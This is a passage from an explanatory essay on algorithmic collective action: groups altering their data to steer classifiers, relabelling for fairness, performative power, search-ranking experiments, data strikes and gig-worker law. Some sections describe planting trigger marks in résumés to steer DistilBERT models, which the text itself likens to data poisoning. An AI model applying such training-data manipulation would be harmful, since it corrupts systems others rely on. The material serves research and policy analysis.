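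Success also increased with the number of training passes over the data. A firm that trains its model more thoroughly therefore makes it easier to steer, as the role of ε in the bound suggests. Success depended little on how often members inserted the dash.

These results are from 2023, and they come from a narrow task and a model that was small even then. The researchers also picked the collective's members at random and changed their résumés themselves. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) used DistilBERT again and left large language models to future work. The researchers expected larger models to be at least as interesting to test, because earlier research suggests that small amounts of data influence complex models more easily. But none of these experiments measures how large a collective would have to be to steer a current commercial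 model.

### Private training weakens the signal

A firm can make its model harder to steer without intending to, by training it with differential privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result of training. In ordinary training, the firm computes an adjustment to the model from each file in a batch and applies the average. A common way to make training private is to limit the size of each file's adjustment and then add random noise to the total.

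Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crowding Out the Noise* that both steps work against a collective. The limit restricts how hard members can push the model, and the noise deflects the push. The limit's effect can be calculated using Hardt and colleagues' analysis of collectives that aim for a whole model and not just a mark. Suppose that, at the model the collective wants, honest files pull the model away with an average strength of 1, while each member's file can pull it back with a strength of 9. A collective of 10% of the population can hold the model there, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. If the firm limits every pull to 3 and this doesn't affect the honest files, the collective needs 25%.

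Solanki and colleagues derived lower bounds on a collective's success that depend on its size and on the strength of the privacy guarantee. They also simulated collectives during the training of neural networks on several datasets and found that private training reduced the collectives' influence. A collective can still succeed under a strict guarantee, but it is harder. So a firm that protects individuals' privacy can weaken their influence as a group, even if it only intends to comply with privacy rules.

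### Who bothers to join

Even a collective that could succeed has to attract members, and outsiders may benefit without joining. Hardt and colleagues adapt a classic argument by the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose joining costs *c*, members get a benefit equal to the collective's success *S*(α), and outsiders get a fraction *q* of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile if *S*(α) − *c* is more than *q* · *S*(α), in other words if

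*S*(α) > *c* / (1 − *q*).

If joining costs 0.2 and outsiders get 60% of the benefit, people will join once success exceeds 0.5. Beyond that point the collective sustains itself, because everyone is better off as a member. A union or another sponsor could pay the early members until the collective is large enough. But if outsiders get 90% of the benefit, success would have to exceed 2. Its maximum is 1, so nobody joins without being paid.

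A planted mark may be particularly easy to free-ride on, because anyone who learns what it is can add it to their own file after the firm has trained its model, without having helped to plant it. Keeping the mark secret would presumably reduce free-riding but also make it harder to recruit members.

The college's applicants have a worse problem. Someone who copies a planted mark gets at most what the members get, but an applicant who takes the full 2 points of coaching gets twice as much as those who hold back. This is true however many people hold back, so restraint never becomes self-sustaining.

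Members may also depart from the plan by mistake. Karan and colleagues give the example of a campaign to raise the ratings of romantic comedies, whose members may disagree about which films count. Research on other kinds of collective action has found that groups need ways to punish members who don't cooperate. In Karan and colleagues' simulations, every member did exactly as planned, so the results may overstate what a real group could achieve.

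### When collectives get in each other's way

Several collectives may try to steer the same model, perhaps without knowing about each other. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with two collectives, each inserting its own character and aiming for its own target class. In one pairing, success rates fell from nearly 100% when each collective acted alone to as little as about 25% when both acted.

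The likely cause was the tokenizer, the program that turns text into units a language model can process. The two collectives used different characters, neither of which appeared in the honest résumés, and the tokenizer converted both to the same unit. The model therefore received one mark with two conflicting labels, a problem neither collective could easily have known about. To succeed, one of the collectives needed nearly twice as many members as the other. In another pairing, the characters occasionally appeared in honest résumés and the tokenizer converted them to different units. Those two collectives helped each other when both were small. When two collectives used different marks but wanted the same label, neither lost much.

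Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their ratings in a film recommender. A group trying to promote some films and a group trying to demote others interfered with each other, even though the researchers had chosen groups with tastes as different as possible. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the guarantee for one collective to several. If the classifier is the best possible one, a collective with a share α of the population has a success of at least

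1 − ξΔ(1 − *A*)/α − ω*R*/α.

*A* is the combined share of all collectives, and *R* is the combined share of those that want a different label. ω is the largest share of another collective's altered files that look like this collective's marked ones. The first penalty comes from honest files, as before, and the second from rivals.

Suppose two collectives of 1% each want different labels and use marks that appear in 1 honest file in 10,000. If their marks never overlap, each is guaranteed 99% success. If a tenth of the rival's files resemble its own, the guarantee drops to 89%. If all of them do, as with the characters that the tokenizer failed to distinguish, there is no guarantee. Collectives that want the same label don't reduce each other's guarantee, however much their marks overlap.

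These formulas assume unlimited data. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for finite samples and classifies the other collectives as allies, neutral or adversaries. Suppose four collectives each have 10% of the population. If they plant the same label on the same files, they are about as strong as a single collective of 40%. If they plant signals on different files, each is only as strong as its own 10%. If they plant different labels on the same files, all four normally lose the guarantee.

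A collective can calculate its guarantee from its own members' files and a little information about the others, such as their combined effect on the files it cares about. If it knows only their total size, it can still get a weaker guarantee by assuming they are all adversaries. Guarantees are also harder for small collectives to get when samples are finite. When four collectives wanted the same label and together had 40% of 500,000 records, their average guaranteed success was 97% if they were similar in size. It was 25% if one of them had nearly all the members, because the other three were too small to get any guarantee.

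Battiloro and colleagues tested the 2026 guarantees on classifiers they trained on synthetic data and on US census data, with two collectives altering the records. They tried 30 combinations of the collectives' aims and sizes on each dataset. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, met the guarantee in all 60 cases, and logistic regression met it in 58. The two failures occurred where a linear model couldn't fit the altered data well, which violated the assumption that the classifier is close to the best possible one. In 17 of the 60 cases, however, the guarantee was so weak that any classifier would have met it.

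## Fairness when the disadvantaged group moves first

A collective can also use its data to make a firm's rule fairer. Methods for treating groups more equally usually reduce accuracy somewhat, so a firm that cares only about accuracy has little reason to adopt one. *Fairness for the People, by the People* (Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) studies what a minority can do without the firm's cooperation. Some of its members change the labels they report, and the firm trains on the altered data as usual.

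### Equalised odds

They measured unfairness mainly by equalised odds, which compares people in different groups who have the same true outcome. A lender satisfies it if good borrowers have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and bad borrowers do too. The violation is the average of the two gaps:

½ × (gap among good borrowers + gap among bad borrowers).

Suppose a lender accepts 90% of the majority's good borrowers and 70% of the minority's. It also accepts 20% of the majority's bad borrowers and 10% of the minority's. The gaps are 20 and 10 percentage points, so the violation, which is their average, is 0.15.

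A violation of zero doesn't mean that the rule is any good. A lender that accepts everybody satisfies equalised odds perfectly.

### Erasing a signal

The method adapts an idea from Hardt and colleagues, who studied how a collective can erase a signal as well as plant one. Let *g*(*x*) be the file *x* with some piece of information removed or replaced. Video makers, for instance, might want a platform to ignore the length of their videos. The collective succeeds to the extent that the change makes no difference to the firm's decision:

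*S*(α) = Pr[ *f*(*x*) = *f*(*g*(*x*)) ].

Members leave their features alone and report the label that is most likely for *g*(*x*) in honest data. If the firm's classifier is the best possible one for the data it receives, then

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − (2(1 − α)/α) · τ.

α is the collective's share of the population, and τ is the average, over people, of the largest difference that the information makes to the probability of any label. For a collective of 30%, the factor in front of τ is about 4.7. The guaranteed success is then 91% if τ is 0.02 and 77% if τ is 0.05. If τ is above about 0.21, there is no guarantee.

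For example, suppose 45% of honest borrowers with a certain kind of file repaid, where 60% would have repaid without the signal. Fewer than half repaid, so the best classifier rejects these files. If 30% of the people with such files join the collective and all report "repaid", the firm sees a repayment rate of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45, or 61.5%, and accepts them. About 10% would have been enough here, but the bound has to cover less favourable cases.

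Ben-Dov and colleagues choose *g* to turn a minority member into the person she would have been in the majority. She then reports the label that person would probably have had. They prove that, against the best possible classifier, the collective succeeds completely if and only if changing a minority member's group would never change the firm's decision about her. This condition is a form of counterfactual fairness, and it leads to equalised odds only under certain causal assumptions.

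Complete erasure might also require some majority members to report a worse label than they have. Ben-Dov and colleagues assume that majority members would refuse, so only minority members take part, and they only change unfavourable labels to favourable ones.

This makes the bound harder to apply. If a minority makes up a fifth of the population, 30% of it is only 6% of everybody, and for a collective that size the bound guarantees nothing unless τ is below about 0.03. If minority membership can be determined from the files, the same argument applies within the minority, where the collective's share is still 30%.

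### Choosing whose labels to flip

Nobody can observe the label a person would have had in another group. The collective therefore gives each member with an unfavourable label a score for how likely a favourable one would have been, and flips the labels with the highest scores. Ben-Dov and colleagues propose three ways to calculate the score:

- Train a model on majority members only, and use the probability of a favourable label that it predicts for the minority member.
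- Find the majority members whose features are most similar to hers, and count how many of them have a favourable label.
- Find the most similar majority members who have a favourable label, and measure how far away they are on average. The closer they are, the higher her score.

The last two can disagree. A member whose three nearest majority neighbours all have favourable labels gets the top score by counting, even if all three are very different from her. But she may rank lower by distance than someone whose favourable neighbours are closer, even if that person has a few unfavourable ones in between.

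### What a few flips can do

In a small constructed example, Ben-Dov and colleagues reduced the violation from 0.13 to 0.03 with only 6 flips, while the error rate stayed at about 0.15.

They then tested the methods on six public datasets. COMPAS records whether criminal defendants in Florida reoffended, Adult and ACS-Income record whether Americans earn more than $50,000, and HSLS contains high school students' exam results. They grouped people by race in these four. The fifth dataset contained pictures of birds, grouped by whether the background was land or water, and the sixth contained online comments, grouped by whether they mentioned Christians or Muslims. They ran each test ten times with randomly chosen collectives and measured the results on unaltered data.

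Larger collectives reduced violations more, but the improvement levelled off once they included about 30% of the minority. Choosing members by any of the three scores took fewer flips than choosing them at random, but no score was best on every dataset. The distance score did best on COMPAS and no better than chance on the bird pictures.

Too many flips made the violation rise again, because the unfairness shifted from the minority to the majority. In the lender's case, this might look as follows if the majority's acceptance rates stay the same:

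| | Minority's good borrowers accepted (majority: 90%) | Minority's bad borrowers accepted (majority: 20%) | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 70% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Some flips | 84% | 16% | 0.05 |
| Too many flips | 96% | 40% | 0.13 |

The levelling-off results use the number of flips that worked best on the test data. A real collective would have to guess when to stop, so it would probably do somewhat worse.

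The loss of accuracy was small, with error rates in the main comparisons on COMPAS and ACS-Income varying by only about a percentage point. Ben-Dov and colleagues compared the collective with two methods a firm can use: FARE, which transforms the features before training, and calibrated equalised odds, which adjusts a trained classifier's decisions. Both could reduce the fairness violation to zero, which the collective could not, but they made far more errors when they did. When errors stayed close to those of the ordinary rule, the collective reduced the violation about as much as the firm's methods did.

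### What a minority can't do alone

Even a fully coordinated minority may be unable to make the rule fair. Ben-Dov and colleagues construct a population with four well-separated clusters, one for each combination of group and true label, in which the majority vastly outnumbers the minority. Every minority member with an unfavourable label flips it. A linear classifier still uses the boundary that fits the majority, which cuts through the middle of both minority clusters. The firm then classifies every majority member correctly, but accepts half of the minority's qualified members and half of its unqualified ones. Both gaps are 50 points, so the violation is 0.5. This unfavourable case doesn't set a limit for every population, but it is consistent with the experiments, where no collective reduced the violation to zero.

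The collective also needs some data on the majority. With the first scoring method, files from just 10 majority members gave about the same trade-off between fairness and error as files from all of them, although the collective might have to flip more labels. Wrong guesses about the missing labels weaken the guarantee. If a share ρ of the guesses is wrong, the penalty in the bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ). For the 30% collective with τ at 0.05, guessing wrong a fifth of the time lowers the guaranteed success from 77% to 61%. Members can also make mistakes in carrying out the plan, and *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that noise in their labels was particularly damaging to collective action.

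Relabelling also assumes that the same features determine the label in both groups. Suppose a firm screens candidates for management, and good candidates from the majority have degrees while those from the minority have practical experience. The firm then learns little about how good a minority candidate is by comparing her with similar majority members, because they lack her kind of experience.

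The most serious restriction is that people must supply their own labels. Viewers do this when they click on a recommendation, and patients when they report their pain after a treatment. But a defendant can't change the record of whether he was arrested again, and a borrower can't change a default to a repayment in the lender's books. Several of the datasets cover people who could not have changed their labels, so experiments on them test only the statistics of relabelling.

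### Correction or misreport?

Suppose a woman has never had a loan but has paid her rent on time for ten years, and the lender's data doesn't show it. Ben-Dov and colleagues give the example of people like her reporting paid rent and bills as repaid loans. The label would then reflect something true about her that the lender had not recorded. The firm could also do this relabelling itself, since some older fairness methods use similar rankings to flip labels in the training data. If it has no incentive to do so, the people it misjudges may have no remedy except to change the data themselves. Hardt and colleagues likewise regard collective action as users legitimately pursuing their own interests, but acknowledge that it is technically close to data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt a model's training data.

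Now suppose she did default, but a similar person in the majority would probably have repaid, perhaps with help from wealthier relatives. Her disadvantage may be unjust, but she still defaulted. If members report such defaults as repayments, the lender will accept more people who can't repay. This will harm those people, as well as the lender and other borrowers, who never agreed to bear it. Ben-Dov and colleagues themselves warn that malicious groups could use collective action to harm others, and suggest that it may need regulation.

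The first woman's label corrects a gap in the record, but the second woman's hides a fact. The scoring methods can't distinguish the two cases because they measure only how closely a member resembles successful people in the majority. A collective that wanted to make only corrections would need evidence about each member. The measured loss of accuracy is also ambiguous because the researchers counted errors against the recorded labels. If those labels were biased, some of the extra "errors" may have been better decisions.

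People also disagree about whether algorithms should favour marginalised groups. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that liberals and members of racial minorities were more likely to support algorithms that explicitly do this, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group tended to see such algorithms as another form of discrimination.

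### When the firm already trains for fairness

Some firms train their models to do well on the groups they serve worst. One method first trains a weak classifier, then gives extra weight to the files it got wrong and trains again. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, showed that this changes how much a collective's files count. If the firm multiplies the weight of misjudged files by λ, the collective's effective share is

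α_eff = α · (λ*P*_C + 1 − *P*_C) / (λ*P* + 1 − *P*),

where *P*_C is the weak classifier's error rate on the collective's files and *P* is its error rate on all files.

A small collective tries to teach the classifier something that the rest of the data contradicts, so the weak classifier gets most of its files wrong and the firm gives them more weight. Once the collective is large enough for the weak classifier to learn its pattern, the extra weight goes to other people. Suppose λ is 5 and the weak classifier misjudges 10% of everyone else's files:

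| Collective's actual share | Errors on its files | Effective share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 14% |
| 15% | 80% | 35% |
| 30% | 2% | 25% |

In this example, the collective loses influence when it grows from 15% to 30%. In the experiments, small collectives did better against two methods of this kind than against ordinary training, while large ones did worse. The advantage turned into a disadvantage at about 20% of the population on artificial data and about 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

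Other fair learning methods keep changing the weights during training, and the firm picks the best version by testing each on separate validation data. With one such method, the success rate of a collective of 30% swung between almost zero and almost 100% during training. When the validation data contained none of the collective's files, the collective had no success against the most accurate version. A firm that checks its model on data from a trusted source can therefore block a collective without trying to detect it.

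These tests were about planting a signal. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues expected their observations to help with erasing one too, but left that to later work. It therefore isn't known whether a firm's own fairness training would help or hinder a minority that relabels its data.

### Acting on a model that is already in use

Relabelling works only if the firm retrains on the new labels. A firm can avoid them by training on data from before the collective formed. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) proposes a method for a model that stays fixed. Members pool the queries the platform allows them and use the answers to train an imitation of its model. They then work out small changes to their pictures that make the imitation more likely to recognise them correctly, and apply these changes to the pictures they submit.

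Modestly sized collectives closed most of the accuracy gap for the worst-served groups on two standard image datasets and on FairFace, a dataset of faces. The changes also worked when the platform's model was larger than the imitation model. Pooling could use fewer queries than acting alone once five to ten people contributed. Users who acted alone needed up to 308 times as many queries in total for similar accuracy.

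In this method the firm moves first, and users game the rule it has fixed. Like the activists who post screenshots to avoid faulty moderation, they do it to correct the firm's mistakes. Bhange and colleagues call this corrective action. The method relies on members' honesty, however, because similar techniques can push a model towards a wrong answer. It has also been shown only for pictures, where small changes take almost no effort, and a loan applicant has no equivalent change to make.

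### How groups would divide the gains

Ben-Dov and colleagues measure how a minority's action affects the gap between groups, but not how much each person gains or gives up. If action by 30% of the minority is enough, the other 70% can benefit without changing anything. They cite evidence that minority members do join collective action when their community or the media encourage it, but none of their experiments included the choice of whether to join.

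The results that favour the individuals-first order treat the population as one player or consider only its average payoff. An average can rise while one group loses, as the uncoached applicants did when the coached half moved first. Battiloro and colleagues note that real collective action has usually come from several separate groups, which differ in size, strategy and goals. If a majority and a minority both anticipated the firm's next rule, the majority would have more data to steer it with, and might also find its own features easier to change. The theorems showing that individuals gain by moving first don't establish whether the minority would gain, or how much.

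## Who holds the leverage

A minority that relabels its data can make a firm's rule fairer only if the firm keeps training on those labels. If the firm switches to older data, the minority loses its influence, however well it coordinates. Leverage, the ability of one side to shift the outcome in its own favour, therefore depends not only on the order of play but also on what each side can promise, how fast it can react, whether the other side needs its data, and how much it would lose by leaving.

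### Four sources of leverage

A side can commit if others believe it will keep to its choice after they respond. This is usually easier for firms than for individuals. A lender is a single decision-maker that can publish a cutoff, and a regulator can hold the lender to it. Applicants who agree to stop at 1 point of coaching have nobody to enforce the agreement, and each gains by breaking it.

Being able to react fast is almost the opposite of being able to commit, because a side that can easily revise its choice will struggle to convince anyone that it won't. Online platforms usually have the advantage in speed because they can retrain within hours, while a lender that waits up to two years to learn who defaulted does not. Reacting fast limits the damage from a surprise, but it also lets the other side lead by choosing first and anticipating the response.

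Individuals control the new data they produce, but the firm keeps the old data and often records the outcomes itself. A video platform needs its viewers' clicks, but a bank doesn't need borrowers to tell it whether they repaid. One person's data hardly matters to a large firm, so only groups get much leverage from their data.

The side with the better alternative can more easily leave. An applicant with a second loan offer can ignore the first lender's demands. Firms can end the relationship too. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) notes that people who work through apps can lose their income overnight when a platform deactivates their accounts. A platform with more couriers than orders loses almost nothing by dropping one.

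### A lead that the firm can take back

Suppose that the college and the lender from earlier sections can each choose how often to refit their rules, and that their applicants coordinate perfectly. The college's loss is 0.90 if it leads and 0.75 if it follows, so it refits often and lets applicants lead. The lender makes no mistakes if it leads and misjudges 9.5% of applicants if they lead with the plan described earlier, so it announces a cutoff and keeps it. Both groups of applicants are equally well organised, but only the college's applicants get to lead, because the college also benefits when they do.

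The college could also slow down again, or add a constant term to its formula, which would leave applicants with no gain even though they still moved first. Individuals have a secure lead only if they control the pace themselves, so the two sides may compete over timing.

### How far a firm can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure how much influence a firm has, which they call performative power. It is the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

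*P* = max over *f* in *F* of (1/*n*) Σ E[ dist( *z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*) ) ].

- *F* is the set of changes that the firm could make at a given moment.
- *z*(*u*) is person *u*'s data now, and *z*_f(*u*) is what the data would be after change *f*.
- dist measures how far apart the two are, and the sum runs over all *n* people.

The lender's data are applicants' apparent scores. Suppose its cutoff is 600 and true scores are evenly spread, with a tenth of applicants in every 20-point range. If it moves the cutoff to 620, applicants with true scores between 580 and 600 stop buying points, and their apparent scores fall by 10 points on average. Those between 600 and 620 start buying points, and their apparent scores rise by 10 on average. The scores of a fifth of applicants change by an average of 10 points, so the average change across all applicants is 2 points. No other cutoff would change scores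 more, so the lender's performative power is 2 points.

If the lender could set a separate cutoff for each person, it could set each cutoff almost 20 points above that person's true score. Nearly everyone would then move to reach their cutoff, and the lender's performative power would be close to 20 points. Hardt and colleagues prove that full personalisation gives a firm the most power it can have.

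A good alternative reduces the lender's leverage. If applicants can get something worth 1.2 units elsewhere, this lender's loan is worth only 0.8 units more to them, so they will buy at most 8 points. The lender's performative power falls from 2 points to 0.32, and its most accurate cutoff falls from 620 to 608.

The measure is flexible enough that *Performative Prediction* applies it to a service whose traffic predictions change which roads people take. A navigation service that steers drivers away from a flooded road uses its power over them well, so an investigator who shows that a firm has power still needs a separate argument that it is harming anyone.

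### Learning and steering

A firm can improve its results by fitting its rule better to the data it has, or by steering people towards data that suit it better. Let φ be the rule in use and θ a new one. In the earlier notation, the firm's loss under the new rule splits into two parts:

*L*(μ_BR(θ), θ) = *L*(μ_BR(φ), θ) + [ *L*(μ_BR(θ), θ) − *L*(μ_BR(φ), θ) ].

The first part is the new rule's loss on current data, and the part in brackets is the change in loss once people respond. If the lender moves its cutoff from 610 to 620, the first part is 10%, because on its current files the new cutoff would reject every good borrower between 600 and 620. The second part is minus 10 percentage points, which a lender does not observe if it learns only from its files.

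Steering can't achieve much without performative power. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that simply fits its rule to current data ends up with a loss at most 4λ*P* above the best possible, where λ is the most that the loss can change when a person's data move by one unit. If λ is 1 and *P* is 0.01, steering can improve the result by at most 0.04. The college has no performative power at all as long as it uses positive weights, because its applicants take the same coaching at any of them. That is why leading gave it nothing that plain retraining didn't. (The bound needs a loss that changes smoothly, so it doesn't cover the lender's count of mistakes.)

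Competition can remove this power. Suppose two identical lenders each earn 1 unit on a good loan and lose 1 on a bad one, and applicants go to whichever has the lower cutoff. The lenders undercut each other until their losses on bad loans cancel their profits on good ones. If one of them then raises its cutoff, its applicants go to the other lender without changing their files. If it lowers its cutoff, it loses money. It can't change anyone's behaviour without losing money, so its performative power is zero.

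Economists know the same result for prices, where two sellers of identical goods can be enough to push the price down to cost. The result depends on the two services being perfect substitutes, which few online platforms are. Two firms that collude regain the power of a monopoly. Zero power also isn't ideal for everyone, because the two lenders make many loans to people who can't repay.

### An experiment on search results

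In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own price-comparison service in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. The case depended partly on how many visitors a website loses when Google moves it down the page, which is a question about performative power.

To measure it, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that rearranged search results pages before people saw them (*An engine not a camera*, 2024). For each new search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide the ads and shopping boxes, or combine such changes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay to notice. The extension recorded the position of each click but not what people had searched for.

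Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when people might have behaved differently, and clicks on pages the extension couldn't read reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the top result lost |
|---|---|
| Down one place | 44% |
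| Down two places | more than half |
| Ads and shopping boxes present | 44% |
| Down one place, with ads and shopping boxes present | 66% |

In the first row, the top result's share of all clicks fell from 43% to 24%. The last two rows cover only the 3.2% of cases where Google would normally show a shopping box. They compare pages that had the ads and boxes with pages where the extension had hidden them.

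Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results by clicks would therefore tend to keep whatever ranking it started with, so each of these rankings is close to a stable point. Google's order wasn't arbitrary, though, because its top choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also consider what this could mean for a price-comparison site. Suppose 80% of its visitors come from Google, 70% of those visitors arrive when it ranks first or second, and a small rearrangement reduces its clicks from those positions by about 53%. Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

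The researchers had contacted the participants themselves, so the sample doesn't represent all searchers. But the Commission had found a similar effect in British data when a result dropped two places. This is good evidence that a search engine can redirect a large share of clicks at once without anyone's agreement, though it doesn't measure how websites would adapt or how many users would leave if the results became noticeably worse. The Commission's case included a test on Bing that ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. This suggests that even a powerful firm can't use all its power for long.

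### Withholding data

Individuals can also use the firm's dependence on their data. *Data Leverage* (2020) describes three ways the public can use data against technology companies. In a data strike, people withhold their data by using a service less or using it with privacy tools. They can also supply misleading data, as a collective does when it plants a signal, or give their data to a competitor.

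A strike needs far more people than a planted signal does. Suppose the part of a model's error that more data would remove shrinks with the square root of the number of files. If 30% of users withhold their files, that part grows by only about 20%. Doubling it would require 75% of users to strike. A small group could do more damage by withholding most of the data about people like themselves, but the model would then get worse mainly for the strikers.

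A firm can also keep using a model it trained before the strike. *Data Leverage* therefore ties the success of strikes to regulations that force firms to retrain or delete their models. Without such rules, a strike does the most harm to a firm whose model goes out of date quickly. An email provider that faces new spam every day needs fresh data much sooner than a lender with twenty years of files.

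When people leave a firm for a competitor, they take their data with them and improve the competitor for everyone else, which reduces the first firm's performative power. *Common Ground* (2026) gives the examples of academics who left Twitter, now X, for Bluesky and queer women who moved from TikTok to RedNote.

### Couriers who declined cheap orders

Couriers can refuse work one order at a time. In 2019, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two drivers for the American food delivery company DoorDash, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They had noticed that when a driver declined an order, the app seemed to offer it to another driver for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents. They asked drivers to decline every order that paid less than $7. A driver who declines an order raises the pay only for whoever is offered it next, so the plan needs many participants.

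A simple model shows how many. One order arrives every minute and a delivery takes 30 minutes, so 30 drivers are just enough to keep up. Each order starts at $4 and goes to a random idle driver. If that driver declines, the pay rises by 25 cents and the app picks at random again, possibly the same driver. Campaign members decline anything below $7, and everyone else accepts any offer. An order reaches $7 only after 12 refusals in a row, so if members make up a share *q* of the idle drivers, this happens with probability *q*¹².

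| Members among idle drivers | Orders that reach $7 | Average pay when a non-member takes the order |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | $4.25 |
| 80% | 7% | $4.81 |
| 90% | 28% | $5.14 |
| 95% | 54% | $5.32 |

Members wait longer for work, so they make up a larger share of idle drivers than of all drivers. Say there are 60 drivers, twice as many as the orders require, and half of them join the campaign. After driving costs of $3.60 an order, members earn about $1 an hour from these orders and non-members earn more than $2. Each driver would earn 40 cents an hour if nobody declined orders, so everyone gains from the campaign, and non-members gain most. In general, the campaign raises drivers' average income at any level of participation. When there are too many drivers, though, joining pays better than staying out only if the surplus is small and enough others join.

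A shortage of drivers changes this. With 30 drivers or fewer, at most one is idle when an order arrives, and the app keeps offering that driver the order until it pays $7. A member then earns $6 an hour more than a non-member, even if nobody else joins. Drivers could create a shortage by working in shifts. If all 60 joined and half of them worked at a time, each would earn as much in a day as when all 60 worked together, in half the hours. But shifts are harder to organise than declining orders, and splitting a small group leaves fewer people declining at any moment.

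Real platforms often have a large surplus of workers. One large Asian city had between 200 and 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs. A member of a #DeclineNow group complained that the companies keep bringing in new people who accept low offers because they don't know any better.

Drivers in one Facebook group tested the strategy. Those who accepted everything earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, while those who declined low offers earned $21.15. This supports being selective, but it doesn't show that the campaign raised pay, because a driver who picks the best orders will earn more even if the app never raises an offer.

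### Disclosure and platform law

Laws can shift leverage by changing what each side knows and may do. The European Union's main attempt to do this for platform workers is the Platform Work Directive of 2024. Simet and Bacciarelli estimate that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status*, the directive presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform controls and directs them, and the platform has to prove otherwise.

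The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) summarises a European Commission statement on the directive. Workers get the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Their representatives get the right to be informed and consulted.

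Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported the next day that only four had done so, and that unions feared other countries would weaken their existing labour laws. Three of the four were Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is listed with them in the keywords of Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). On 1 December, about half of the remaining countries were still debating legislation. The Commission has urged governments to act quickly, and late countries risk fines.

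Disclosure helps workers predict the firm, which they must do to move first. It can also strengthen the firm, because a platform that has to publish its rule can commit to it more credibly, and in games like the lender's, the firm needs commitment most. The right to consultation may therefore shift more leverage than the right to information, since consultation gives workers a body that can negotiate over the rule and coordinate their response.

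Employment status would partly replace one kind of leverage with another. An employee presumably couldn't decline every order under $7 the way a self-employed courier can, but wouldn't need to if the law guaranteed a minimum wage.

Firms may also find ways around the rules. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery, where a courier may work for a subcontractor instead of the platform. The paper supports requiring platforms to employ couriers directly, an idea that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, has also raised. In early November the Bundesrat was still waiting for a draft bill from the government.

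Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, asks whether workers will see harmful decisions clearly enough to challenge them. Many freelancers stay on a marketplace for months while receiving fewer and fewer invitations from clients. A courier knows what to contest when the app closes their account, but a freelancer who drops from the first page of results to the third may never learn of the change.

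### What would settle the question

The best argument that firms keep the advantage is that they can combine several sources of leverage without persuading anyone. A platform can test a change on millions of users, choose how often to retrain, fall back on old data and replace workers who refuse its terms. It can also read the forums where people make their plans. In the search experiment, which measured part of this power on real people, moving a result by one place had a large effect.

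The best argument that small groups have leverage is that a firm has to learn from data it can't fully check. In the résumé experiments by Hardt and colleagues, altering a tiny share of the résumés was enough to steer the model. But the firm in those experiments never looked for the group, and Karan and colleagues found that a second group could undo most of the first group's success.

For now, the evidence for the firm's leverage is stronger, because researchers have measured firms' power on real users but have studied small groups' power mostly in simulations. A fair test would let both sides respond. Researchers could recruit volunteers on a working platform, randomly assign some to follow a shared plan, and track the platform's decisions through several rounds of retraining. If a group of 1% of users still had an effect after the firm learned of the plan, small groups would have real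 leverage. If the effect vanished at the next retraining, or the group had to keep growing to maintain it, the firm would hold more leverage.

A test with couriers would vary how many drivers decline low offers in different cities and compare the pay of members and non-members. It would have to run long enough to show whether the platform recruits more drivers or stops raising its offers. Platforms already have the necessary records, and workers' representatives may be able to request some of them under the directive's information and consultation rights.
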